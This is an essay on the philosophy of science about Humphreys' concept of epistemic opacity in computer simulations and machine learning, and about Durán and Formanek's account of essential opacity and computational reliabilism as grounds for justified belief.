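# Juan Manuel Durán on essential epistemic opacity and Paul Humphreys' legacy

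## What did Paul Humphreys mean by epistemic opacity?

In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to a person who relies on it without knowing everything about it that matters for knowledge. Computer simulations are the standard example. A simulation can run through so many steps, so fast, that no scientist can follow them, yet scientists use its output to draw conclusions about next week's weather or the next century's climate. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined epistemic opacity, and the term now sometimes bears his name. Schliesser (2026), for example, calls it "Humphreys opacity" when writing about AI in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*.

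Humphreys (1950–2022) studied logic and physics at Sussex, then statistics and philosophy at Stanford, and taught in Virginia from 1978 until he retired in 2021, according to the University of Virginia's memorial page, *Paul Humphreys*. Juan Manuel Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, accepts that simulations and many other algorithms are opaque in Humphreys' sense, but thinks researchers can still be justified in believing the results. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what Humphreys thought researchers were missing.

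### Simulations and belief in their results

A computer simulation starts from a model, usually a set of equations that describe how a system changes over time. Many such equations can't be solved exactly with pencil and paper, so a computer works out an approximate solution in many small steps. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, gives the example of a British Met Office climate model. A run of the program may produce the number 0.44, which means that the average sea level in the modelled world rises by 0.44 metres over a certain period. Scientists may then conclude that the real sea will rise by about that much if emissions follow a certain path.

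A belief in that conclusion needs a justification if it is to be more than a lucky guess. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, treat a justification as an argument, not necessarily a deductive one, with premises, steps and a conclusion. In the climate case, the premises are the equations and the starting conditions, the steps are the computer's calculations, and the conclusion is the figure for the sea. The argument can fail because the machine solves the equations badly, or because the equations misdescribe the climate. Practitioners call checking the calculation "verification" and checking the model "validation". Humphreys' notion of epistemic opacity concerns the calculation, which leads from the model to the output.

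### The book of 2004 and the dispute with Frigg and Reiss

Humphreys had begun to work on these ideas in a 1994 essay. In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys (2004) compared computational methods to scientific instruments. Simulations widen the range of mathematics that people can apply to the world, much as telescopes and microscopes widen what they can observe. But in a passage that Beisbart quotes, Humphreys calls the relation between the first and last states of many simulations opaque, because most steps between them "are not open to direct inspection and verification".

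Some philosophers thought that this literature had exaggerated how philosophically new simulations were. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss granted that simulations were new and important science, but held that they "raise few if any new philosophical problems". They rejected four claims that they found in the writings of Humphreys and others: that simulations create parallel worlds, that they require a new theory of knowledge, that they require a new account of how models relate to things, and that simulating is a distinct kind of activity between theory and experiment. They dealt only briefly with the calculation itself, classing two problems as purely mathematical: how close the approximate solution comes to the true one, and how much error results from the computer storing a limited number of digits. They agreed that whether the model fits the world is a serious question,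 but said it arises just as much for models that a person can solve by hand.

Frigg and Reiss used the example of a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. The equation has an exact solution when the hinge is locked, but only a numerical one when it is free. They argued that the model still relates to the world in the same way, because the symbols for angle, position and momentum mean what they meant before.

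Frigg and Reiss did concede that when a simulation disagrees with the data, the modeller cannot tell whether the assumptions or the algorithm are at fault. With an exactly solvable model, the modeller knows that the fault lies in the assumptions. Frigg and Reiss saw this as a new instance of an old difficulty, the Duhem problem (a test bears on several assumptions at once). It is also close to what worried Humphreys, since somebody who could check every step of the calculation would know which was at fault.

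Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, answered that Frigg and Reiss had missed the main point, which is that computational science moves human beings away from the centre of the theory of knowledge. Philosophers from Locke and Hume to Quine and Kuhn had assumed that the knower was a human being or a community of them. Humphreys wrote that a growing number of fields now have "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". He used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities.

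Humphreys listed four novelties connected with this predicament, the first of which was essential epistemic opacity. Another was how a simulation applies a theory to the world. He replied that the pendulum example concerns only the meaning of the symbols, whereas applying a theory also includes connecting it to data, and in a simulation a computation on a real machine replaces a deduction. A third was the role of time. Code becomes a simulation only when it runs, and a weather forecast is worthless unless the run ends before the weather it predicts. The last was that philosophers, who had been content to ask what is possible in principle, must now ask what scientists can do in practice.

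Humphreys replied to the charge that the remaining problems were mathematical by saying that mathematics has often raised philosophical questions, as non-Euclidean geometry and Gödel's incompleteness results did. That is true, but it shows only that a problem can be both mathematical and philosophical. An argument that opacity is a philosophical problem has to rest on the notion of opacity itself.

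### The two definitions

The 2009 paper defines two kinds of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a knower at a given time exactly when the knower does not, at that time, know every epistemically relevant element of the process, meaning every element that matters for knowledge. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to a knower exactly when the knower's nature makes it impossible for them to know every such element. Humphreys explains in a footnote that his 2004 book used only the term "epistemically opaque", and that he had since come to think it useful to distinguish a weaker and a stronger sense.

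Opacity in either sense is relative to a knower. The same program may be opaque to the scientist who uses it but not to the engineer who wrote it. Humphreys' "cognitive agent" need not be human, so a process opaque to every person might be transparent to another kind of knower. Beisbart suggests that when Humphreys calls computational science opaque without saying to whom, he is most naturally read as meaning opaque to a human of average ability.

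The weaker definition also includes a time. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* points out that a person's knowledge can improve, so a process that is opaque to them today may be transparent to them later. For example, a student might run a short program on Monday and have worked through every line by Friday. The stronger definition doesn't include a time. It depends on the nature of the knower, which San Pedro assumes does not change from week to week.

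One unknown relevant element is enough to make a process opaque, so the weaker condition is very easy to meet. Humphreys leaves it to the reader to define "partially" and "fully" opaque. He says that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. Durán's list for algorithms, in his lecture slides *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, includes function calls, conditional statements, arithmetical operations and error handling, along with practices and metrics.

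Beisbart uses a dilemma to argue that this leaves the notion unclear. If the elements are large, such as the state of the whole modelled climate at a given date, they plainly matter, but there are few enough for a scientist to examine in the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are small, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters, and if most do not, the simulation is again not opaque.

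The second half of the dilemma looks weaker than the first. A single wrong addition early in a run can spoil everything computed after it, so each addition matters to a person whose only ground for belief is the calculation, though it need not matter to someone with another ground. Durán and Formanek later replaced Humphreys' phrase with "steps of the justification", and Beisbart agrees that this removes the unclarity.

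### Proofs, and the hybrid scenario

Humphreys explains relevance by a comparison with mathematical proof. One mathematician may regard a step as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to state. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, extends the comparison to contrast proofs with large computations. Mathematicians can, and often do, survey a proof from the premises to the theorem, which is how they come to be justified in believing the theorem, but nobody can survey a large computation this way. The extension is fair, since Humphreys immediately goes on to say that no human can examine and justify every element of the processes behind a simulation's output.

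He makes that statement about what he calls the hybrid scenario, in which people deal with science that machines carry out at least in part. He contrasts it with an automated scenario, in which machines do all of the science and a philosopher could ignore human limits altogether. Humphreys says he finds the automated scenario more interesting, but he expects science to stay in the hybrid one for the near future. Human limits matter there because people still have to read the output and decide whether to believe it, so the representations used must suit both the machines and their users.

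Mathematical proofs, like simulations, can be too long for a person to survey. The first proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours suffice for any map, relied on a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, too many for a person to work through by hand in a reasonable time. Humphreys acknowledged that simulations resemble computer-assisted proofs in this respect, and added that simulations came earlier.

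Humphreys was firmer in holding that the sources of opacity in computing are very different from those in large research groups, which divide their work so that no member understands all of it. During the French Revolution, for example, teams of human computers divided the work of producing enormous mathematical tables, each person doing a small part without needing to understand the rest. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay by Schliesser, describes how Charles Babbage used this project as a template for his calculating engine. The process was opaque to the workers but not to the master mathematician in charge, who could in principle check each step. Nobody is in that position with a modern simulation.

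### Slowing the computation down

In his 2004 book, Humphreys used a thought experiment, which Durán quotes at length, to explain why nobody can occupy that position. It concerns a "computationally irreducible" computation, one whose final state can be reached only by going through the steps. If the computation ran slowly enough for a human being to examine each step as it occurred, the process would become transparent. Only its pace would have changed, so its pace must have made it opaque. Humphreys concluded that the need for computational speed is the source of all epistemic opacity in this area.

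A machine that performs a billion steps a second completes a trillion steps in about seventeen minutes. A person checking one step a second, without sleep, would need about 31,700 years. If the program had only a thousand steps, slowing down would be enough, since the person could check them all in about seventeen minutes. So "speed" in Humphreys' argument has to cover the number of steps as well as their rate. If 31,700 people shared the trillion steps, the check would take about a year, but each person would know only a tiny fraction of the computation.

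Scientists cannot accept the slower pace, because they use computers to get answers that they could not otherwise get in time. Humphreys rejected the reply that people could, in principle, work out anything in a simulation without a computer, calling it a "philosophical fantasy". It does not help actual scientists that someone with unlimited time could check the computation. Opacity belongs to the method that scientists have to use, not to the pendulum or the climate. Humphreys allowed that it would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to the equations, since there would then be no long computation to follow.

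Humphreys therefore concluded that people must stop insisting on transparency in computational science, because they cannot avoid the need for speed. Seeing into a computation can still be worthwhile, but scientists cannot make it a condition of accepting the result.

An example in Humphreys' 2009 paper reveals a weak point in the thought experiment. Discussing simulations in which large-scale patterns emerge from many small interactions, Humphreys cites the physicist Steven Weinberg on a glass of water. If a computer followed every molecule, it would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature. A reader with unlimited time could go through the whole tape and still not understand what the water was doing. Similarly, slowing a computation down gives a person access to its steps, but not necessarily an understanding of why it produced its result. That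 access may be all that transparency requires on Humphreys' definition, because the definition mentions knowledge but not understanding.

Humphreys said in 2004 that explaining what should replace transparency would take "an extended work in itself", though he thought the prospects "not hopeless". He did not give an explanation in 2009 either; Durán and Formanek observe that he pointed out the problem and offered no solution. In a 2020 lecture, he considered one candidate, the reliability of the process, and argued against it.

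Humphreys returned to opacity in a 2021 preprint, *Epistemic Opacity and Epistemic Inaccessibility*, whose opening Durán reproduces in the slides. It keeps both definitions as they were in 2009. Humphreys agrees with commentators that they also fit processes that involve no computation, such as the workings of a sophisticated instrument, and he sets out to distinguish opacity from what he calls epistemic inaccessibility. He also describes ways to reduce opacity. The largest change concerns its causes. He now names "representational opacity" as an important source in some deep neural networks, which are programs that learn from data by adjusting very many numerical weights, and he traces other sources to differences between pure and applied mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier view that speed is the root cause of opacity. Even if such a network ran slowly enough for a person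 to check every multiplication, that person could still not know what the numbers represent.

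## When is opacity essential, and when could it be removed?

Humphreys' weaker definition covers everything relevant that a person doesn't know about a process, including what they could easily find out. Opacity is contingent if the same person could remove it, for example with training, time, documentation or better-built software. It is essential if nothing like this would help, because the obstacle is the kind of knower the person is. Telling the two apart requires settling what "know" and "impossible" mean in Humphreys' definitions, and he said little about either. Durán and Formanek tried to clarify both terms in 2018.

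### Having the steps and checking them

Durán and Formanek begin with an older puzzle about infinity. Mathematicians know that every composite number has a prime factorisation, though nobody can go through all the natural numbers. They prove such truths by methods like mathematical induction, which raises the question of what justifies those methods. Durán and Formanek think simulations raise a similar question, since they also involve more steps than a person can examine.

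The reconstruction starts from the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". They argue that a process with such elements differs from a mere sequence of events. They read the process as a justification and its relevant elements as the steps of an argument. A change of voltage in a processor would then matter only because it carries out a step that supports the output.

Next they ask how someone could fail to know the steps. The person may lack access to them, perhaps because the computer produces and discards them too fast to follow or because the person's memory is too small. But even someone with a complete printout would have to check that each step follows by the rules. Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable if it is finite in length and the person can check it in a finite time, an idea they take from the philosophy of mathematics.

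In Durán and Formanek's final version, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of the justification. Read literally, this requires both failures, so a process isn't opaque to someone who has a printout of all trillion steps but can't survey them. Durán and Formanek clearly want it to be, because they present the failures as two separate ways of not knowing. Their definition of essential opacity avoids the problem by requiring that the person cannot both access and survey the steps, so one failure is enough.

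Their example of a process that is not opaque is a program that displays "hello world", written in machine code by someone who understands the processor's basic circuits and the rest of the hardware. This person can justify every step from what they already know. They don't have to follow the current through each half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits), because they know how one works and may take its result as justified. The same program is opaque to somebody who has never studied hardware, but only contingently, since a course in computer engineering would help.

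### Which kind of impossibility?

The definition of essential opacity depends on what "impossible" means. Durán and Formanek point out that philosophers usually count anything as possible if it involves no contradiction. A person checking a trillion steps involves no contradiction, so on this logical reading even an enormous simulation would not be essentially opaque.

A metaphysical reading would appeal to the essence of the knower. Philosophers have argued about essences since Aristotle, and Durán and Formanek object that only "dogmatic decree" could settle which processes count as essentially opaque. On a physical reading, the laws of nature would set the limit. They object that Newton's physics and Einstein's allow different things, so one would first have to choose a theory. A reviewer objected that what is physically possible doesn't depend on the theory people adopt. Durán and Formanek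 agreed, but answered that people have access to physical possibilities only through some theory.

That dispute hardly matters for opacity, because neither theory determines how long a person can live or concentrate. A simpler reason to reject the physical reading is that it too would probably allow a person to check a trillion steps.

Durán and Formanek adopt what they consider a common-sense reading, on which a process is essentially opaque to humans if they can't justify its relevant elements with finite minds and in finite time and space. On this reading, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. If justification required surveying every step, researchers would not be justified in believing most of their results. Durán and Formanek resist this conclusion by appealing to reliability.

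Calling this limit "finite" is too weak, because every run that ends has a finite number of steps. Even a trillion steps, checked at one a second, would take a person a finite time, about 31,700 years. But Durán and Formanek say that the exact limit depends on the knower, so the practical limit is a human working life, or the time before somebody needs the answer. This limit is imprecise, since checking a billion steps at the same rate would take about 32 years, which is close to a working life.

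Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, accepts calling opacity that rests on such practical limits essential, provided that nobody takes the word to mean that the opacity is rooted in the process itself or would exist in every possible world. For Greif, opacity is essential to the extent that a knower has no realistic way to overcome real-world constraints. This use of the word is reasonable, because no amount of training will enable a person to survey a trillion steps, and there are clear cases even if the boundary is vague. But the word can mislead, because an exact solution to the equations would, as Humphreys allowed, remove the opacity without any change in human beings. A particular computation can therefore be essentially opaque to people even if the scientific question behind it need not remain opaque.

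### Newman's objection from software engineering

Julian Newman (2015), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, argues that when simulations are opaque, the cause is their developers' failure to follow good engineering practice, not human limitations. ("Technical debt" is a programmers' term for shortcuts that make software harder to maintain later.) He disputes Humphreys' claim that running models on physical machines creates essential opacity. In a passage that Durán and Formanek quote, Newman writes that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", because a modular structure helps developers make fewer errors, find and correct the ones they make, and add new components later. If Newman is right, the opacity of simulations is contingent. People could avoid much of it by writing better software, and they would have less reason to regard computers as a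 superior authority.

Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering produces opacity too. They cite Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute, who distinguish ordinary abstraction, in which a modeller leaves out details of the system under study, from "information hiding". Software that hides information keeps the details needed for lower-level processing but doesn't show them to a programmer working at a higher level. For example, a climate modeller may call a routine that solves a set of equations without seeing how it arranges numbers in memory. Durán and Formanek conclude that some opacity is unavoidable even in well-made software, because a person may be unable to relate the program to what physically happens in the machine.

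This reply has limited force. The climate modeller can often read the routine or ask the person who wrote it. Information that engineers hide in this way is usually still available, so the opacity is contingent by any ordinary standard. The "hello world" example counts against the reply, because the programmer who ignores the inside of a half-adder still understands it. Durán and Formanek do show that good engineering doesn't automatically make a program transparent to everyone who uses it.

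A better answer would have been that modular design makes the text of a program easier to understand, whereas Humphreys was concerned with what happens when the program runs. Ten clearly written lines can make a computer perform a trillion operations, and making those lines clearer doesn't reduce the number of operations.

Newman could also reply that if a person may skip the inside of a half-adder they understand, they may skip the inside of a routine they have proved correct. Proof by induction can cover every repetition of a loop, just as it covers every natural number. So a large number of steps does not make a justification unsurveyable if the person can deal with them in groups. It is doubtful how far this works for a whole climate model. John Symons and Jack Horner, whom Durán and Formanek also cite, argue that nobody could test every possible path through a piece of software within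 any human timescale. A program with a hundred independent yes-or-no choices has about 10<sup>30</sup> paths. Newman's objection is therefore strongest for small programs with a clear structure, and it leaves much opacity in the large ones that worried Humphreys.

Other sources of opacity are contingent. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites Jenna Burrell's list of sources: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. People can learn to read code, and companies can publish it. On this list, only scale and complexity could make opacity essential in Humphreys' sense.

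### Degrees of opacity, and opacity without a limited knower

A large simulation can be opaque for several of these reasons at once, so it is awkward to ask simply whether its opacity is essential. San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees. Even essential opacity does, but the nature of the knower limits how far they can reduce it.

San Pedro's example is a simple pendulum. If θ is the angle of the swing, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *L* the length of the pendulum, the equation of motion is

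d²θ/dt² + (*g*/*L*) sin θ = 0.

San Pedro treats this as an equation that needs a numerical solution, and hence a simulation. (Mathematicians can in fact write down an exact solution, but it uses special functions that people normally evaluate by computer.) For small swings, sin θ is close to θ, and an expert can replace one with the other. The equation then has a familiar solution,

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(*g*/*L*) t),

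where θ₀ is the angle at which somebody releases the pendulum. A person can follow every step of this derivation, so San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge has removed the opacity completely, and that simulations are not necessarily opaque.

One might object that the simplified problem no longer involves a computer simulation. San Pedro replies that simulating, in a broad sense, includes choosing and simplifying the model, and that both methods end in a table of numbers. A more serious difficulty is that the expert has changed the question. Using θ for sin θ introduces an error of about half a per cent at 10 degrees but 57 per cent at 90 degrees, so the simplification doesn't help someone who wants to know about large swings. San Pedro also considers whether expert knowledge may itself be opaque, in which case the simplification only moves the opacity elsewhere. That seems wrong for the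 pendulum, since any student can check the approximation. It is more plausible in climate science, where modellers rely on rules of thumb that few outsiders could assess.

Despite these problems, one can still treat opacity as a matter of degree and say that documentation would remove some of a climate model's opacity, but that the rest would remain because of the number of steps in its computation.

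San Pedro and Humphreys both define opacity relative to a knower. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that this is incomplete because some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the knower's limitations or respond to changes in them, and so cannot be explained by them. Alvarado calls such cases "agent-neutral" and "agent-independent". If they exist, sorting opacity into what a person could remove and what human nature prevents them from removing is not enough, because for some opacity a better knower would make no difference.

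A clear case is hard to find. Suppose a stray particle flips one digit in a computer's memory during a run and leaves no trace. Afterwards, nobody could work out from the program why the result was odd, however clever or patient they were. But a being that watched all the hardware during the run would have seen it happen. A defender of Humphreys can always imagine a more powerful knower in this way and blame the opacity on the limits of the actual ones. It is questionable whether this explains anything, since any hidden fact could be described as a limitation of the people it is hidden from.

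### Beisbart's super-scientist

Beisbart imagines Susan, a super-scientist without these limits, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation and has checked every step. She may know that a variable rose above 1 at a certain step, and what values it and two other variables had just before, without realising that those values are the reason for the rise. She may also be unable to say what the result would have been if one calculation had gone wrong. Nothing is opaque to Susan on Durán and Formanek's definition, but she doesn't understand why the simulation came out as it did.

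Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Knowing why is easier. Climate scientists can explain a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres in a model by citing the starting conditions, the model's equations, and the fact that the program solves them well enough. Understanding why requires more, such as being able to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have produced 0.32 metres instead. Scientists can find out by rerunning the program with changes, but this takes a lot of processor time. Beisbart cites a figure of about four hours to simulate one month with a low-resolution version of the model. At that rate, simulating 400 years would take 800 days.

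On Beisbart's account, surveying every step is no longer sufficient for transparency. It isn't necessary either, since a scientist with a good enough feel for the model could make the required inferences without checking the arithmetic. The line between essential and contingent opacity also loses its importance, because Beisbart defines opacity by difficulty, which can increase or decrease. Beisbart counts this as an advantage, objecting that opacity defined as impossibility could never be overcome. But Humphreys meant essential opacity to be something people can't overcome, so this is hardly an objection to it.

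Beisbart also complains that Durán and Formanek have only redescribed the well-known problem that nobody can verify a simulation by hand. That is largely true, but this is the problem that bears on justification. A scientist who can't explain the 0.44 metres may still have good grounds for believing that it follows from the model. Susan lacks something other than grounds, since hers are the best possible.

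### Every number and still no explanation

Ordinary researchers who use machine learning are in a position rather like Susan's. They can print out all the weights of a neural network and, if the network is small, repeat its calculations by hand. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that deep neural networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, but holds that people cannot know which algorithm a network carries out, because the algorithm developed during training and no programmer wrote it.

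This also affects what someone would gain by surveying the steps. Checking the calculation in a climate simulation shows that the result follows from equations that scientists have some grounds to accept. A network that looks for tumours in X-ray images calculates its answer from an image and a large set of weights. Checking every multiplication would confirm that the network gives the answer "tumour", but it would give a doctor no reason to think that the patient has a tumour unless the doctor already had a reason to trust the weights.

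Florian Boge distinguishes two dimensions of opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* summarises "h-opacity" as concerning how a network learns and "w-opacity" as concerning what it learns. Greif notes that either can occur without the other. People may be able to interpret the predictions of a model whose workings are obscure, while information about a model's workings may not reveal what it has learned from the data. Greif adds that scientists have always tolerated some ignorance of how their models work, but were never supposed to be ignorant of what their models represent.

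Humphreys' late notion of representational opacity includes some opacity that is essential and some that could be removed. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that Humphreys applied the notion to the content of a network and to unknown details of how training updates the weights. Scientists can say what each feature means when they choose the features a model uses, but a network constructs its own, which may not correspond to anything with a clear meaning in the field.

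The designers of a network have full access to the training process but may still not understand it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore concludes that this "learning opacity" is not only a matter of limited access.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) also uses two senses of opacity. In the first, the algorithm is a black box, with so many functions, variables and data that people can say little about how it sorts its data or why it behaves as it does. In the second, human limits prevent any person or group from knowing which of these elements are relevant to a given output. This second sense goes beyond the 2018 definition, since Susan could survey every step and still be unable to tell which ones mattered.

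Durán nevertheless describes both senses as a lack of justification. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could be justified in believing the output of an opaque algorithm, which is the opposite of what Durán thinks. The description makes sense only if it refers to the particular justification that people would get from inspecting the algorithm.

Whether people could ever remove the opacity of neural networks is an open question. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which affects users but not experts, from the "standard" opacity of machine learning, which experts also face and cannot easily relieve. This description leaves open the possibility that experts could relieve it with difficulty. Researchers in explainable AI, who develop methods for making AI systems easier to understand, treat opacity as a technical problem that they can in principle solve.

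Schliesser, writing about large language models in June 2026, deliberately leaves open whether their opacity could be removed. He calls "Humphreys opacity" a design feature of these models. Neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and it isn't obvious that they could always do so afterwards. This makes it hard to learn from failures. Aircraft carry recorders that help investigators reconstruct a crash, but language models have no equivalent, and investigators may be unable to tell which instructions or internal states caused an unexpected output. Replying to a reader, Schliesser did not rule out that future developments will make the internal steps easier to audit.

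Three months earlier, Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, had leaned towards treating the ignorance as pragmatic, a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the resources needed to survey how it came about, while allowing that it might have a deeper source. Thinking in terms of resources is helpful for secrecy or missing documentation, where someone could pay to have the opacity removed. It is less helpful for a trillion steps, which no single person could survey with any amount of resources. Nobody yet knows what it would take to find the meaning of a network's weights, or whether there is any meaning to find.

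In the earlier post, Schliesser uses an example from the mathematician Terence Tao, who compares an AI system that finds a proof to a helicopter that drops people at their destination without showing them the way. Schliesser writes that no method currently exists for recovering how the system reached the proof, though some reverse engineering may become possible with time and effort. But on Durán and Formanek's definition, only the justification has to be surveyable, and in mathematics the justification is the proof. If the proof is short enough for a mathematician to check line by line, the theorem is not opaque to that mathematician, however obscure the search that led to it.

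## How can a result be justified if nobody can check the computation?

The sceptical argument that Durán and Formanek resist runs roughly as follows:

1. A researcher is justified in believing the result of a computation only if they can survey the steps that led to it.
2. Human beings cannot survey the steps of most processes in computational science.
3. Therefore, researchers are not justified in believing most results of computational science.

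The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting a premise. Durán and Formanek reject the first premise but accept the second. They think justification can come from "procedures external to the simulation itself", and they use Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism to explain how.

### Reliable processes and the amendment of 2018

On Goldman's view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. For example, Peter is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because he counted, and counting small numbers usually gives the right answer. A single success is not enough, since it might be luck. Goldman compares a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine, which makes it likely that the next cup will be good too.

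According to process reliabilism, if a person S believes a proposition p at a time t as a result of a reliable process m, then S's belief in p at t is justified. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism restricts this to cases where p concerns the results of a simulation and m is a reliable simulation. If they are right, the first premise of the sceptical argument is false, because S can be justified in believing p without surveying the computation.

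Standard process reliabilism doesn't require a user to have any reason to think that the process behind a belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek object that it therefore can't account for the effort scientists put into testing their programs. They partly restore the JJ-principle, according to which a method yields justified beliefs only if the method is justified. A user still doesn't have to justify the computation, but must have reasons for trusting the methods used to establish its reliability.

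Durán and Formanek use the example of Schelling's model of segregation, in which households of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. Researchers usually place the households at random initially, using a random number generator. If the generator is faulty and tends to put similar households together, it may be causing the division instead of the preferences. They conclude that trust in the result depends on a chain of reliable processes.

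However, the example doesn't support the amendment. A faulty generator makes the simulation unreliable whatever anybody believes about it, so belief in the result is already unjustified on Goldman's original view. The parts of the simulation have to be reliable, but it doesn't follow that the user needs reasons to think they are. The appeal to scientific practice is more persuasive, because a researcher who had no idea whether anyone had tested the generator would seem careless, even if it happened to work perfectly.

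Requiring users to have reasons for their trust starts a regress. The test of the generator relies on statistics and may itself be a program, so the researcher needs reasons to trust those too. Durán and Formanek admit in a footnote that they cannot say where the chain ends. If it can end with a reliable method that nobody has reasons to trust, it could have ended with the simulation, and if it can't, a sceptic can ask for reasons at every link. Most theories of justification face some version of this problem, not just computational reliabilism. In practice, the chain is useful when its later links are easier to check than the simulation, for instance when a person can solve a simple equation by hand and compare the answer with the program's.

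### Four sources of reliability

The 2018 paper lists four sources of reliability, the first of which is verification and validation. Engineers verify code by checking that its numerical methods work as intended. They verify a particular calculation by looking for input mistakes, numerical errors and mistakes in the analysis of the output. They validate a model by comparing its results with measurements.

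The second source is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several models with different structures and look for a result they all share. Such a result is less likely to be an artefact of one model's simplifications. The third source is the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed, though a technique with a good record in one field may fail in another. The last source is expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek count as experts on the simulation both a physicist who knows the theory but nothing about the code and a programmer who knows only the code.

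They consider verification and validation strong sources, and expert knowledge on its own a weak one, because it can be idiosyncratic. But they give it more weight in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. This is hard to reconcile with reliabilism, because a lack of data makes scientists depend more on expert judgement without making that judgement more likely to be right.

### Two models of an epidemic in Italy

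Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with a study of simulated influenza, *Comparing large-scale computational approaches to epidemic modeling* (2010), in which Ajelli, Gonçalves and colleagues ran two models of the same outbreak. One was an agent-based model that represented each of Italy's 57 million inhabitants separately and assigned each a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace. The other, GLEaM, divided Italy into 39 areas around airports and treated people of the same age group within an area as interchangeable.

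The imaginary outbreak began in Hanoi. In both models, people became infectious two days after infection on average and remained so for three. The team tried three values of R₀, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune, and ran each model 50 times. The epidemic most often peaked two to four days later in GLEaM than in the agent-based model. The models agreed less well about how many people the epidemic would affect:

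| Group | R₀ | GLEaM | Agent-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 1.5 | 36% | 26% |
| All ages | 2.3 | 56% | 49% |
| Aged 60 and over | 1.5 | 28% | 16% |
| Aged 60 and over | 2.3 | 49% | 35% |

At the lower R₀, the gap for all ages is about 5.7 million people. It narrows as R₀ rises, but among people aged 60 and over it widens slightly, from 12 to 14 percentage points. Ajelli and colleagues attribute the gap to GLEaM's simpler representation of contacts, which leaves out households and workplaces.

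Durán and Formanek infer from the models' agreement about the peak that the core of both corresponds well to "the actual timing of the epidemic". But Ajelli and colleagues deliberately studied a hypothetical epidemic and did not compare the models with real data. The two models also shared their assumptions about the disease, and the agent-based model took its imported cases from GLEaM. If people really became infectious after four days, both models would probably get the peak wrong in the same direction.

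The agreement does show that the timing of the peak depends little on how modellers represent contacts. The disagreement is also informative, because a later comparison, *The effects of local homogeneity assumptions in metapopulation models of infectious disease*, found a similar overestimate when a model ignored differences between households. Robustness analysis can therefore expose a weakness in a model, but it can't confirm an assumption that all the models share.

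### The 2026 version

Durán has since extended computational reliabilism to machine learning, and contrasts it with transparency. According to transparency, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if somebody has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm reached it that way. According to computational reliabilism, the person is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithmic system. Such a system produces true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time, and people must have built and maintained it according to a range of reliability indicators.

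The 2018 formula made reliability sufficient for justification. The new definition also makes it necessary, which seems too strong. A mathematician who has checked a short proof line by line is justified in believing the theorem, even if the program that found the proof is unreliable. Durán could reply that this belief rests on the proof and not on the program, but then checking the steps is still another way to be justified when people can do it.

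Durán sorts the indicators into three types. The first, technical performance, includes how people collect data, test the algorithm and deal with errors. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, did badly on these indicators. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

The second type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns whether the algorithm draws on established theories, concepts and expertise. Durán describes an algorithm that does not do so as "just a bunch of data analysis", but thinks its outputs can still be justified if scientists later assess them against what they know. Local practice also matters. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, often disagreed with doctors in South Korea and Denmark, despite its success in the United States.

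Durán calls the third type the social construction of reliability. It includes scientific debates, attempts to replicate results, and checks of whether an output fits accepted beliefs. One of his examples is a model that predicted a low risk for pneumonia patients with asthma. The prediction was statistically accurate, but doctors objected to it. They had expected the model to assume that everyone receives the same care, when patients receive different care depending on their background.

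Probably not all of these indicators make an algorithm reliable. A debate may reveal an error or prompt someone to fix it, but scientists' acceptance alone doesn't make an algorithm right more often. An algorithm can also be right most of the time without containing any established theory. Durán holds that technical performance and scientific practice are each necessary but not sufficient for reliability. Given his own definition of reliability, it would be more plausible to treat many of the indicators as evidence of it.

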